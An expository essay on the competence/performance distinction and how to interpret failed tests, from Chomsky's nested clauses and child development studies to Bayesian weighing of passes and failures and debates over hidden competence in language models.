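# Competence and performance: how to read a failed test of what a system knows

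## What competence and performance mean, and why a failed test is ambiguous

In linguistics and psychology, competence is the knowledge or capacity that a test should detect. Performance is what a person, an animal or a machine actually does on a given occasion, measured against some standard of success. Performance does not always reflect competence. A student who has mastered the syllabus may panic in the exam and fail, while another who has learned nothing may copy from a neighbour and pass. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use these two cases to introduce the distinction in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. The table below adds the ordinary cases, in which performance matches competence.

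| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the material | Ordinary pass | The anxious student |
| Does not know the material | The student who copies | Ordinary failure |

Reading the anxious student's mark as ignorance is a false negative, because the competence is present. Crediting the copier with knowledge is a false positive. A teacher can see from a mark sheet whether a student passed (the column), but has to infer whether the student knows the material (the row).

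How much the teacher should conclude from a failure depends on how often people who know the material fail anyway. Suppose that 100 students know the material and 100 do not, and that 30 of those who know it fail through nerves and 90 of the others fail. One in four of the 120 failures then belongs to a student who knows the material. If a calmer room cuts the nervous failures from 30 to 5, the share drops to 5 in 95, or one in nineteen, and a failing mark becomes much stronger evidence that a student does not know the material. In real research nobody has such figures in advance, so a dispute about one failure tends to become a dispute about the test.

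Nerves and copying are both auxiliary factors, meaning things that affect success but aren't part of the competence being tested. The claim that nerves caused a failure is a performance explanation. Someone who accepts such an explanation for every failure and takes every pass at face value guards against false negatives but not false positives.

### Knowledge of a language and its use

The terms come from Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), which defines competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Chomsky built linguistic theory around an idealised speaker with unlimited memory and unwavering attention. Only in such a speaker would performance directly reflect competence. Ordinary talk is full of false starts, broken rules and sentences that change course halfway. Linguists and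 children learning the language both have to work out from this talk which rules the speaker has mastered.

Speakers are mostly unaware of these rules. Chomsky warned that their reports about their own knowledge may be wrong, and that a grammar should describe what they know rather than what they say they know. So asking a speaker to state a rule is a different test from checking whether she follows it when she talks.

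His best-known illustration of the gap between knowledge and use is a sentence with clauses nested inside one another. In English a relative clause can follow a noun, and a noun inside that clause can take a relative clause in turn:

- The nurse has resigned.
- The nurse who the doctor hired has resigned.
- The nurse who the doctor who the patients trusted hired has resigned.

Most listeners get lost in the longest sentence, although it uses no rules beyond those in the middle one. Chomsky calls such sentences grammatical but unacceptable. Grammaticality belongs to competence, and the rules give the long sentence an interpretation just as they do the shorter ones. Acceptability belongs to performance. An acceptable sentence sounds natural, and a listener understands it immediately without working it out on paper.

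Memory is blamed because a listener has to hold the nurse, the doctor and the patients in mind before any verb arrives, and then match three verbs to them in reverse order. "The patients trusted the doctor who hired the nurse who has resigned" states the same three facts and is easy to follow. Chomsky also cites a formal result that a device with limited memory can process any number of clauses chained like this, while nested clauses eventually exceed its capacity. He argues against building the difficulty into the grammar. A limit on how often speakers may reuse a rule would not explain it, because the difficulty can just as well arise from several different rules, each used once.

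Nesting a clause inside another of the same type seems to be harder than other kinds of nesting, and limited memory alone does not predict this. To explain it, Chomsky also has to assume that listeners cannot easily start a procedure for analysing one kind of phrase while they are still in the middle of the same procedure. He says only that this is plausible. Without independent evidence for such assumptions, linguists can attribute to "performance" whatever the theory of grammar handles badly, and critics within linguistics have complained that this is what happened. Thomas Bever tried to supply some of the evidence in 1970. As Janet Dean Fodor recounts in *Pronouncing and comprehending center-embedded sentences*, he used the difficulty of doubly nested clauses to argue that acceptability sometimes depends on general cognitive strategies, which researchers can also observe in perception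 outside language.

Many failures simply reflect a lack of knowledge. The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), gives the example of English speakers who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

Firestone also describes how psychologists extended the distinction from grammar to knowledge in general. Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea of gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore measured how long infants looked at objects that seemed to float without support. The infants looked longer at these than at objects resting on a surface, which Firestone takes as evidence of knowledge that their poor hand control had hidden. Similarly, chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers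 taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee they named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Signing does not require a human vocal tract, so his failure strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

### Two definitions of competence

Firestone, much like Chomsky, defines competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". Millière and Rathkopf note a possible objection to applying this definition to machines, because "knowledge" may be a notion that fits only humans. They offer an alternative, defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success on a task under fair testing conditions. They count conditions as fair when auxiliary factors don't impede the mechanisms behind the competence. Fair conditions also rule out lucky arrangements, such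 as a test whose right answers happen to be very common words.

Both definitions lead to the same conclusions about the anxious student and the copier, but they differ in what a researcher has to show. If competence is internal knowledge, the researcher has to show that the system has certain rules or states, which nobody can see directly, and good behaviour is only evidence for them. If competence is a capacity, the researcher has to show what the system would do with nothing in its way, and can investigate this by changing the conditions and testing again. Suppose a pupil has memorised every product up to 12 × 12 but has no idea how multiplication works. She meets the standard on an examination confined to that table, taken under fair conditions. She lacks competence if it means knowing the rule, but if it means a capacity, the answer depends on whether the standard includes products outside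 the table, such as 13 × 14.

The weak point of the capacity definition is the word "fair". We can't call conditions fair until we have decided which factors are auxiliary, and that is often what is in dispute. A calculator removes an obstacle in a physics exam, but in an arithmetic exam it does the pupil's work for her. Philosophers also disagree about whether language models have any competence apart from their behaviour.

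### Task demands and construct validity

A construct is the unobserved quality a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), formal assessments of construct validity began in psychological testing, which often tried to measure things nobody can verify directly, such as personality. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the construct, so an exam on half the syllabus falls short. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on tests of similar things, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with scores on tests of different things. If marks on a history exam tracked handwriting speed more closely than they tracked marks on other history exams, the exam would lack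 discriminant validity.

Task demands are one threat to validity. Hu and Frank (2024) note in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that the psychological literature has no precise definition of them, but informally they are features of a task that pose a challenge unrelated to the capacity of interest. For example, a child may not understand the question, or may have to remember several pieces of information or hold back a tempting response. Other auxiliary factors, such as the anxious student's nerves, are not part of the task at all. Similarly, Millière and Rathkopf observe that an animal that sees a mark on itself in a mirror may leave it alone because it lacks the motivation to remove it.

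Hu and Frank call a test purer when it has fewer task demands, which they distinguish from being easier. In their arithmetic example, adding 4,786 and 3,957 is harder than adding 7 and 5, but both sums test addition and little else. A question about a girl who has seven marbles and wins five more still requires adding 7 and 5, but it also tests reading. Failing the sum with large numbers is evidence about a pupil's addition, whereas a pupil who fails the marble question may just be a poor reader. Familiar content in a story can also make a problem easier, in which case removing the story would give a purer test and a lower score.

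The same holds for exams. A quiet room and an invigilator both make an exam a better measure of what students know, but the first raises the anxious student's mark while the second lowers the copier's. Replacing written answers with a choice between two options may help a student who writes badly, but it also lets anyone get about half the questions right by guessing.

Difficulty and demand are harder to separate in practice than the arithmetic example suggests. A pupil who adds two four-digit numbers in her head has to remember what she carries, so large numbers tax her memory as well as her addition. Paper would remove the need to remember, so a tester should provide it when testing whether she understands addition, but not when testing mental arithmetic.

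### Language models in brief

Much of the recent argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probability. To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it: p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). The text that a user supplies is the prompt. A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it may well follow one exam question with another. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set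 of data. When that data pairs instructions with good responses, it turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer, which Millière and Rathkopf compare to giving a student pen and paper. Developers of "reasoning models" add more training, partly on selected examples of such steps and partly by rewarding answers that a program can check. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

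A model can fail a benchmark question for reasons that have little to do with the question's subject. If the scoring program accepts only a single letter from A to D and the model writes a sentence, the answer counts as wrong even when the sentence is correct. A tester can also let the model write freely or compare the probabilities it assigns to fixed options. Hu and Frank point out that the model's next-token probabilities are the same either way, but the two methods can still produce different scores on one question. Many models now run inside what the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness, which is code that constructs prompts, calls external tools and processes the answers. The score then depends on both the model and the harness.

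Passes are no easier to interpret. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that models with strong results on established benchmarks of reasoning and language understanding had difficulty with tasks in constructed languages. The tasks and the benchmarks may measure different abilities. The paper does not find this explanation compelling, because it regards abstraction that is sensitive to meaning as a necessary part of much that people call reasoning. A more plausible explanation, it argues, is that at least some of the benchmarks lack construct validity. If so, some of the high scores would be false positives, like the copier's pass. But the poor results on constructed languages are also ambiguous, because an invented language may add task demands of its own.

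## How counting only successes moves competence ever earlier

Developmental psychologists often test children of different ages to find out when they acquire a competence, such as understanding how counting works or realising that other people can hold mistaken beliefs. If they take every pass as proof of competence and put every failure down to an auxiliary factor, the estimated age of onset is the youngest age at which any group has passed any test. Further tests can then lower the estimate but never raise it.

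Few psychologists would defend the rule in that bare form. Psychology in Action's blog post *Competence vs. Performance*, citing a 1997 article by the psychologist Catherine Sophian, describes a milder habit among infant researchers, who tend to look for new tasks instead of asking why infants failed the old ones. When infants pass a new task, the result "trumps" the earlier failures, as if the infants had been able to do it all along and the earlier tests were wrong. But a good account of what infants know should explain the failures as well as the success.

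The post also points out that children rarely learn a skill all at once. A toddler who counts to ten correctly for the first time will make many more mistakes before she can do it reliably. Anyone who dates the skill from her first success will date it early, even if that success was genuine.

Some of the movement towards earlier ages is a real correction. *Competence and performance revised* (2025) explains that researchers who separate competence from performance can design experiments with fewer obstacles, and these reveal competence earlier in development. But under the asymmetric rule, the estimated ages would also fall if there were no hidden competence to find.

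### Flavell and Wohlwill's formula

The psychologists John Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill put the distinction into mathematical form in *Formal and functional aspects of cognitive development* (1969). They were writing about Jean Piaget's theory, in which children acquire general logical operations in stages. Their formula gives the probability that a particular child solves a particular task:

P(+) = Pa × Pb^(1 − k)

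- Pa is the competence term, the probability that the operation the task requires is functional in this child.
- Pb is the task term. It represents the chance that a child who has the operation will also take in and process the task's information correctly, when the task's demands have their full effect.
- k runs from 0 to 1 and represents how well the child copes with such demands. At k = 0 they have their full effect. At k = 1 the exponent is zero, so the task term equals 1 and only competence matters.

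Suppose a child with Pa = 0.8 and k = 0.5 attempts a demanding task with Pb = 0.25. The exponent, 1 − k, is 0.5, so P(+) = 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4. On a purer task with Pb = 0.81, her chance of success is 0.8 × √0.81 = 0.72, although her competence has not changed. Another child, with Pa = 0.4 and k = 1, would also have a 0.4 chance on the demanding task, but a purer task would not help him. A researcher who sees only the 0.4 can't tell these children apart and has to give each child both tasks.

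Carlson and Dillon (1979), in *Effects of Testing Conditions on Piaget Matrices and Order of Appearance Problems*, expected the gap between competence and performance to be widest in children about to enter a new stage, so they chose children of that age and compared a standardised test with a version built around conversation with the tester. Pierre Dasen later extended the formula to comparisons between cultures, where a task that suits children in one country may puzzle children in another. He added a third probability, according to *Cross-cultural research on cognitive development in infancy and early childhood*.

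The formula treats competence and coping with demands as separate quantities. *Competence and performance revised* argues that they are not always separate, because certain performance factors also affect how the competence develops. A rise in k might then cause a later rise in Pa.

The product also makes no allowance for children who pass without the competence, and this limitation matters more for the asymmetric rule. If Pa is zero, the whole product is zero, so a child without the competence never passes. The rule would then be sound, because one pass would prove that the competence was present, however many times the child failed. But Carlson and Dillon note that children sometimes reach the right answer by guessing or by an irrelevant procedure, so a realistic calculation has to allow for such passes.

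### What a pass and a failure are worth

Suppose a psychologist thinks there is a 0.3 probability that three-year-olds have some competence. She tests a group of them, and the group passes if its average score is clearly above chance. A group with the competence passes with probability 0.6, and a group without it passes with probability 0.1. (The figures are invented.)

In 1,000 cases like this, 300 groups would have the competence, and 180 of them would pass while 120 would fail. Of the 700 groups without it, 70 would pass and 630 would fail. Competent groups account for 120 of the 750 failures, so one failure lowers the probability of competence from 0.3 to 0.16. They account for 180 of the 250 passes, so one pass raises it from 0.3 to 0.72.

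A series of tests is easier to analyse using odds, the probability that the competence is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure divides them by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. A pass therefore changes the odds more than a failure does, without any special rule to favour it.

Now suppose that ten laboratories independently test groups that lack the competence. The probability that all ten groups fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.35. That leaves a probability of 0.65 that at least one group passes. (The measure pass@k, which AI researchers use to score repeated attempts at a problem, also credits a single success among many.)

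Suppose further that children acquire the competence at five, and that psychologists run ten tests at each of the ages two, three and four. The probability of at least one pass before the true onset is now 0.96. Under the asymmetric rule, the most likely estimate is age two, the youngest age tested, with a probability of 0.65. Age three has a probability of 0.23 and age four 0.08. If the psychologists had also tested one-year-olds, the estimate would probably have been age one.

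Suppose every laboratory keeps its rate of false passes down to 5%, a common standard in psychology. Thirty tests of children without the competence still produce at least one pass with probability 0.79. At a rate of 1%, the probability is 0.26. So even if every laboratory does careful work and reports its own result correctly, the estimate will still be wrong if psychologists combine the results by keeping only the passes.

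Someone who counts every result reaches a very different conclusion. A starting probability of 0.3 that the system is competent gives odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. One pass multiplies the odds by 6, and each failure divides them by 2.25, so nine failures divide them by about 1,480. That leaves odds of 0.0017, or a probability of about 0.2%. With these figures, competence becomes more likely than not at four passes in ten tests. Three passes leave the probability at 24%, while four raise it to 81%.

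### When all the failures have one cause

The figure of 0.2% assumes that the ten tests were independent, so that whatever spoiled one had no bearing on the next. A defender of hidden competence may well reject this assumption, because ten laboratories may all have used the same confusing question. In that case, the second failure adds little evidence that the competence is missing, and the tenth adds almost none.

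Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that such a question spoils all ten tests. Competent groups pass with probability 0.1 if it does, the same as incompetent groups, and with probability 0.85 if it doesn't. On average, a competent group still passes a single test with probability 0.6, as before, so one failure still lowers the probability of competence from 0.3 to 0.16.

Ten independent failures would reduce the probability of competence to about 0.01%. With the shared question, ten failures reduce it only to 12.5%, since it remains quite possible that the children had the competence and the question confused them every time. One pass and nine failures also give 12.5%, instead of the 0.2% they would give if the results were independent. So a shared obstacle does keep a long run of failures from nearly ruling out hidden competence, but it doesn't justify the asymmetric rule. The probability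 is still well below the initial 30%, and the single pass hasn't raised it, because a group without the competence is just as likely to produce that pass when the question confuses the children.

A test without the confusing question would be far more informative than another repeat. A pass on the new test would raise the probability from 12.5% to 55%, and a failure would lower it to about 2%.

Sometimes the scores give a hint that the tests are not independent. In *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, van der Maas and Molenaar (1992) recount Wohlwill's argument that, on a test with many items, most scores would fall near the middle if children's answers to the items were independent, but may cluster near the bottom and the top if the answers depend on one another. In the example above, competent groups would tend to pass either eight or nine tests out of ten or only one, whereas if the tests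 were independent they would usually pass about six.

Van der Maas and Molenaar describe a study in which P. M. Bentler tested 560 children aged four to eight on conservation, the understanding that, for example, pouring water into a taller glass does not change how much there is. The scores formed two clear peaks. Wohlwill took such peaks as a sign that children move abruptly from one stage to the next. Van der Maas and Molenaar acknowledge that other things can also make answers depend on one another. A misunderstood instruction could have this effect if it affected some children throughout a test. Two peaks are a good reason to doubt that the answers are independent, but they don't show why.

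### Why failures drop out of the count

Failures are hard to interpret, which gives researchers an honest reason to set them aside. Hu and Frank call inferences from failure "especially tricky", for machines as well as humans. When three-year-olds fail a task, a psychologist may suspect their memory, their vocabulary or her own instructions. If she can't tell which, she has no clear finding to report.

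That also makes the study less attractive to publish. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal used the term "file drawer problem" for the worry that studies with positive results reach the journals while the others stay in researchers' drawers. The unpublished studies are hard to count, but leaving them out can badly mislead a reader. If ten laboratories run the test and only the one with a pass publishes, a reader who updates correctly on that result arrives at 72%, when the full record would give her 0.2%. The field as a whole ends up following the asymmetric rule, although no individual in it has adopted it.

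Another cause is that a psychologist can nearly always design a simpler test. If the children fail, she can shorten the story, let them point instead of speak, or measure where they look. She will probably stop when they pass, since there seems to be nothing left to explain. If each test has a false pass rate of 0.1, a group without the competence will take ten tests on average to get its first pass. Simplifying the test may also raise that rate. Suppose the psychologist replaces her group test with a single question that offers one child two options. A child with the competence answers correctly with probability 0.9, but a child without it guesses correctly half the time. A pass on the group test multiplied the odds of competence by 6, while a correct answer to the new question multiplies them by only 1.8. Hu and Frank's distinction between a purer test and an easier one matters here, because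 a new test may raise scores without measuring the competence any better.

A failure is also easy to explain after the event. Children can be tired, shy, distracted or puzzled by the question, and a psychologist who knows them can usually suggest several such obstacles. But she could suggest much the same ones if the children lacked the competence, so being able to name an obstacle is almost no evidence that it caused the failure.

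*Working Memory Capacity as a Dynamic Process* goes further and rejects the distinction between competence and performance altogether. It argues that competence is unfalsifiable because nobody can measure it. This objection is strong against researchers who name a new obstacle after each failure and never test it, but weaker against a researcher who names an obstacle, predicts what will happen without it, and then removes it. She still can't observe the competence directly, but the test can show that her explanation is wrong.

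Psychologists disagree, for example, about whether children understand the principles of counting before they learn to count aloud or each child has to construct those principles. Supporters of early understanding argued that the tasks in unfavourable studies had demanded too much of children's fragile counting skills. *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* tested this by giving two-, three- and four-year-olds both the "easy" tasks that had favoured early understanding and the "hard" tasks that had counted against it. If the hard tasks were too demanding to show what the children knew, many children should have failed those and passed the easy ones. With a few exceptions, the children who failed the hard tasks also failed the easy ones. Supporters could still suspect an obstacle common to both kinds of task, but they would now have to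 identify it and find a way to remove it.

Other explanations of this type have done better. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* examined the claim that young children understand false beliefs but fail when a task overloads them. Three-year-olds heard a story in which an object is moved and a character is left with a false belief about where it is. The experimenters recorded where the children looked, and made the language of the story more ambiguous for some of them. Children who heard fairly clear language showed that they understood the character's mistake, but among those who heard ambiguous language, only the most verbally advanced did. This is good evidence that a language demand can hide understanding at age three, but it doesn't show whether infants have the same understanding, which is the more ambitious part of the claim.

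Researchers still disagree about why slightly older children, from about the age of four, often fail "true belief" tasks, in which they have to predict what a character with a correct belief will do. One side thinks the children understand beliefs but find the question oddly trivial, since nobody in the story is mistaken. The other side, led by William Fabricius, thinks they don't yet understand beliefs and rely on a simpler rule about what the character can see. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks* notes that those who say a competence is sometimes masked can accept failures in many tasks, so long as children succeed once the obstacle is gone, while those who say it is absent have difficulty explaining any success that requires it, even in one well-chosen condition.

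Most of the experiment's results fitted both accounts. But the children succeeded in one condition, which made the question less trivial while keeping the feature that causes the errors on Fabricius's account. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a reply to Fabricius, argues that his account cannot explain this result. It grants that a modified version might survive, but that version would no longer say that the children lack the competence. Here it is reasonable to count a success for more than many failures, because one account had predicted it in a condition where the other predicted failure.

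### When a success deserves more weight

The usual defence of treating successes and failures differently is that a failure has more possible causes than a well-controlled success. A child can fail a counting task because she can't count, or because she is bored, forgetful, shy or confused. If the experimenter has ruled out guessing and accidental cues, there may be few ways to pass without knowing how to count. This defence is right within limits that can be stated exactly.

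Let m be the probability that a group with the competence fails (the rate of masking), and f the probability that a group without it passes (the rate of false passes). A pass multiplies the odds of competence by (1 − m)/f, and a failure divides them by (1 − f)/m. If competent groups pass more often than incompetent ones, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure exactly when f is smaller than m.

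In the earlier example, m was 0.4 and f was 0.1, so a pass deserved more weight than a failure. One pass outweighed two failures but not three. For the single question with two options, m is 0.1 and f is 0.5, so a failure deserves more weight. A correct answer multiplies the odds by 1.8, whereas a wrong answer divides them by 5. Someone who counted only the correct answer would therefore ignore the stronger evidence.

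Whether one pass is still evidence of competence despite nine independent failures depends on both rates. The table again starts from a probability of 0.3.

| Competent groups pass | Incompetent groups pass | Probability of competence after one pass and nine failures |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 10% of the time | 0.2% |
| 60% of the time | 1% of the time | 0.7% |
| 10% of the time | 1% of the time | 65% |

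Making false passes ten times rarer does little in the second row, because a group that passes 60% of the time would very rarely fail nine tests out of ten. In the bottom row, masking is also very common, so we would expect a competent group to fail about nine times, and the one pass becomes persuasive evidence of competence. Anyone who relies on one success therefore needs reasons to think both that false passes are rare and that masking is common. One success establishes competence regardless of the failures only if false passes are impossible.

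The case for heavy masking is strongest close to the true age of onset. Carlson and Dillon expected competence and performance to diverge most at that point, and competent infants may also fail to produce a clear result in the small groups common in infant research. Well before onset, infants have no competence to mask, so every pass is false. The researcher doesn't know which situation she is in, because she is still trying to find the age of onset.

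A success can also have many causes. In many infant experiments, researchers show one stimulus until the infants lose interest and then see whether a new one revives it. Bertenthal and Longo (2002) caution that an "indeterminate number of factors" could explain the renewed interest. It shows only that the infants can tell the two stimuli apart. To credit them with more, an experimenter has to rule out simpler differences between the stimuli. If every experiment contains the same accidental cue, ten passes may be little better evidence than one, just as ten failures were when they all came from the same confusing question.

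### Counting only failures

The opposite rule is to treat every failure as proof that the competence is absent and dismiss every pass as luck or a trick. A group then counts as competent only if it passes every test. A competent group with a 0.6 probability of passing each test has about a 0.006 probability of passing all ten of ten independent tests, so the rule gives the wrong result for that group more than 99% of the time.

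Suppose the children who acquire the competence at five also get better at handling the demands of the tests, so that their probability of passing each one is 0.6 at five, 0.8 at six, 0.95 at seven and 0.99 at eight. They are most likely to pass all ten tests for the first time at seven. By then they have had the competence for two years, and have since improved only at coping with memory loads, odd questions and unfamiliar adults. Requiring at least four passes on the same ten tests at each age would have dated the onset correctly about nine times in ten.

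Developmental psychologists have some experience of this error. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, described a shift in the field from regarding preschool children as cognitively incompetent to granting them at least some competence. Looking for better tests after each failure was a reasonable way to correct the earlier view. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, think the neglected mistake in research on language models is again to overlook the auxiliary factors that can make a competent system fail.

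## Arguments over what counts as extraneous, and whether a language model has hidden competence

An auxiliary factor can hide a language model's competence only if the model has competence that its behaviour does not show. In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023), the linguist Roni Katzir denies that any model has such competence. He was replying to Steven Piantadosi, who had proposed language models as serious theories of how people know and use language.

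People often misread nested sentences like the one about the nurse, but they often get them right with more time. Noise and lack of sleep also affect how well they do. Katzir takes this as evidence that people know the rules but struggle to apply them in real time. He argues that language models have no such gap between knowledge and use, and that "their behavior directly reflects their competence". In his view, if a model misreads a sentence, its knowledge is at fault, and extra time or memory will not help.

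To illustrate this, Katzir gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang" and asked what the mouse and the cat did. (The mouse sang, and the cat taught the mouse.) The model answered that the sentence was too ambiguous to interpret, and gave the same answer when he told it to think a bit longer. GPT-4, a newer model, generally seemed to interpret such sentences correctly, which he attributes to better competence.

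Katzir meant the exchange only as an illustration, and it would be a poor test of his claim. Such a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do more computation on a question only by writing more before it answers. GPT-3.5 just apologised and repeated itself. Having it first list the verbs and match each one to its subject would be a fairer equivalent of extra time. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, point out that models can correct errors when the prompt includes examples or when they write out their reasoning before answering. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment in which a reasoning model scored higher on difficult mathematics and science questions when it could write more intermediate text. Katzir may have been right about GPT-3.5 in this exchange, but extra resources help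 many models on many tasks.

On the conceptual side, Hu and Levy take Katzir to mean that a model's parameters and the preceding text completely determine its next-word probabilities, and that the model computes these every time, without fatigue cutting the computation short. But the preceding text includes the tester's wording of the question. If one wording produces the right answer and another the wrong one, Katzir's principle makes the same model both competent and incompetent. He could avoid the contradiction by crediting the model only with the competence to answer the first wording, but then every failure is a failure of competence by definition, and calling it one adds no information to the score.

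His main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because he was asking whether models are good theories of human language, and any systematic difference from people counts against them as theories. If people correct a misreading when they reread a sentence and a model does not, the model is a poor theory of human language, whatever abilities it may have.

### Sentence probabilities as competence

Hu and Levy take no side on whether models are good theories of human language. They suggest that if we distinguish competence from performance in a language model, its competence is most naturally the information in the probabilities it assigns to strings of words, and its performance is its responses to prompts. For example, a tester can compare the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", or ask the model which sentence is better English. To answer, the model has to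 report a judgement as well as register the difference. In their experiments, comparing probabilities directly nearly always gave the best scores.

This gives researchers something definite to measure, but it isn't quite competence, because the prompted answer comes from the same network's next-token probabilities. The direct comparison makes fewer demands, so it is a purer test in Hu and Frank's sense, but other factors can still affect the result.

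One of these factors is how common the words are. Katzir gave GPT-4 the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. Only "destroys" is grammatical, because the subject is the duck, but the model chose "are". Katzir concludes that language models cannot tell what is likely from what is grammatical. His evidence is the model's answer to a prompt, a kind of evidence Hu and Levy distrust. But the model might also have assigned "are" a higher probability, because "destroys" is an unlikely verb for a duck. Comparing "is" with "are" would remove most of that difference while still testing the grammar. Hu and Levy's own tests of syntax use matched pairs of this kind.

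The proposal also has a limited range. Hu and Levy acknowledge that some questions are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less well formed. A model may also assign a low probability to the correct result of a long calculation until it has written out the steps. If competence were simply the initial probability, the model would have no competence for any calculation that needed steps, just as a pupil who needs paper for long division would count as unable to do it.

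### Auxiliary oversight and mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" for the tendency to overlook the possibility that a model failed for some reason other than missing competence. They say it can spoil an experiment when the experimenter gives models less support than people, or includes a step that is trivial for people but hard for models. Van Duijn and colleagues note that human participants may receive instructions, practice trials and attention checks while a model gets only the question.

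A sceptic might object that distinguishing competence from performance assumes a mind with separate faculties, one of which can hold another back, and that language models presumably have no such faculties. Millière and Rathkopf answer that the distinction doesn't depend on faculties. Anyone who explains how a mechanism works picks out a few causes and assumes that the others will stay stable or matter little. When that assumption fails, performance can fall even though the mechanism is intact.

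They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models. A task demand adds a separate task, such as giving a verdict on a sentence when the experimenter wants to know only whether the model tracks grammar. A limit on computation at test time leaves the model too few resources for the main task. Interference occurs when one mechanism inside the model disrupts another. They compare this to what happens when a bilingual child fails a vocabulary test because words from her other language get in the way.

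Writing a chain of thought gives a model more computation, but it also requires the model to put its steps into words. To separate these effects, Millière and Rathkopf used an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions, the model assigned "jars" the higher probability, but after more, it assigned the higher probability to "glow sticks", the correct answer.

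One sentence with two possible answers is weak evidence, since more processing might also turn some correct answers into wrong ones. But the model's developers had found that its scores on whole benchmarks rose with more repetitions, which is better evidence that the limit on processing had lowered its scores.

In some small networks trained on arithmetic, researchers found a general method whose results could be disrupted by memorised answers. A critic could say that such a network has only a fragile competence. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can isolate the general method from whatever interferes with it. This is a good reason to think that the method exists, but a weaker reason to say that the network can do arithmetic, because the memorised answers are part of the network. An anxious student, by contrast, can be moved to a quiet room. Someone studying how networks learn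 may care most about the isolated method, while someone who needs correct sums has to judge the whole network.

The second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a model which matches or beats people must lack real competence if it uses a different method. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model which learns a general procedure for addition that no person uses can still add, because the procedure works for new numbers. In an earlier version of the paper, they contrast this procedure with a giant table of memorised sums, which would not count as competence.

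They also see the bias in some linguists, who deny that models have any real competence in syntax even though the models match people's judgements about sentences. If competence in syntax means having the structures that linguists attribute to people, models lack it by definition, and no result could count in their favour. But the charge of bias does not fit every comparison with people. For example, the model that adds by its own procedure would be wrong as a theory of human addition, however well it added.

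### How general is the bias against models?

Millière and Rathkopf say that psychologists who study people draw conclusions about competence from both success and failure, but researchers who study language models draw them in only one direction, "from bad performance to lack of competence". In the earlier version of their paper, they made the slightly more cautious claim that researchers do this "almost exclusively".

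Millière and Rathkopf's evidence consists of individual cases. In a comparison of people and models on nested grammar, the people had received training and feedback, but the models had received neither. In another case, researchers asked models to judge sentences and took the models' poor answers to mean that they lacked grammatical knowledge. These cases show that researchers have made this mistake, but not how often. Millière and Rathkopf suspect the cause is a reasonable wish to avoid crediting machines with human abilities, citing one essay by the linguist Emily Bender.

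Some of their own examples contradict the word "only". They describe a study in which Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that models matched or beat average human scores on analogies, and took this as evidence that the models could reason by analogy. Piantadosi drew even larger conclusions from what models can do with language. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues observe that scientists often describe models in mental terms, for example by asking which moral beliefs they encode. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against both errors, and compare the dismissal of models' abilities to what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial" in the study of animals.

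A survey could settle the matter by sampling papers, recording how often researchers looked for other explanations of a success and of a failure, and doing the same for studies of children. The existing cases support only the conclusion that auxiliary oversight has spoiled some comparisons between people and models. Enthusiasts may also be quick to credit a success, and critics quick to believe a failure.

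### Deciding whether a factor is auxiliary

Everyone in this dispute needs a way to tell an obstacle from a missing part of the ability. Millière and Rathkopf's discussion of grammar tests gives two criteria for an obstacle. Asking a subject to judge whether a sentence is grammatical is a real demand because it lowers scores, and it is auxiliary because making such judgments is conceptually independent of tracking grammar. A child, for example, may speak grammatically but be unable to say which of two sentences is correct. An experiment can show whether a factor lowers scores, but whether the factor is conceptually independent of the ability depends on what we mean by the ability.

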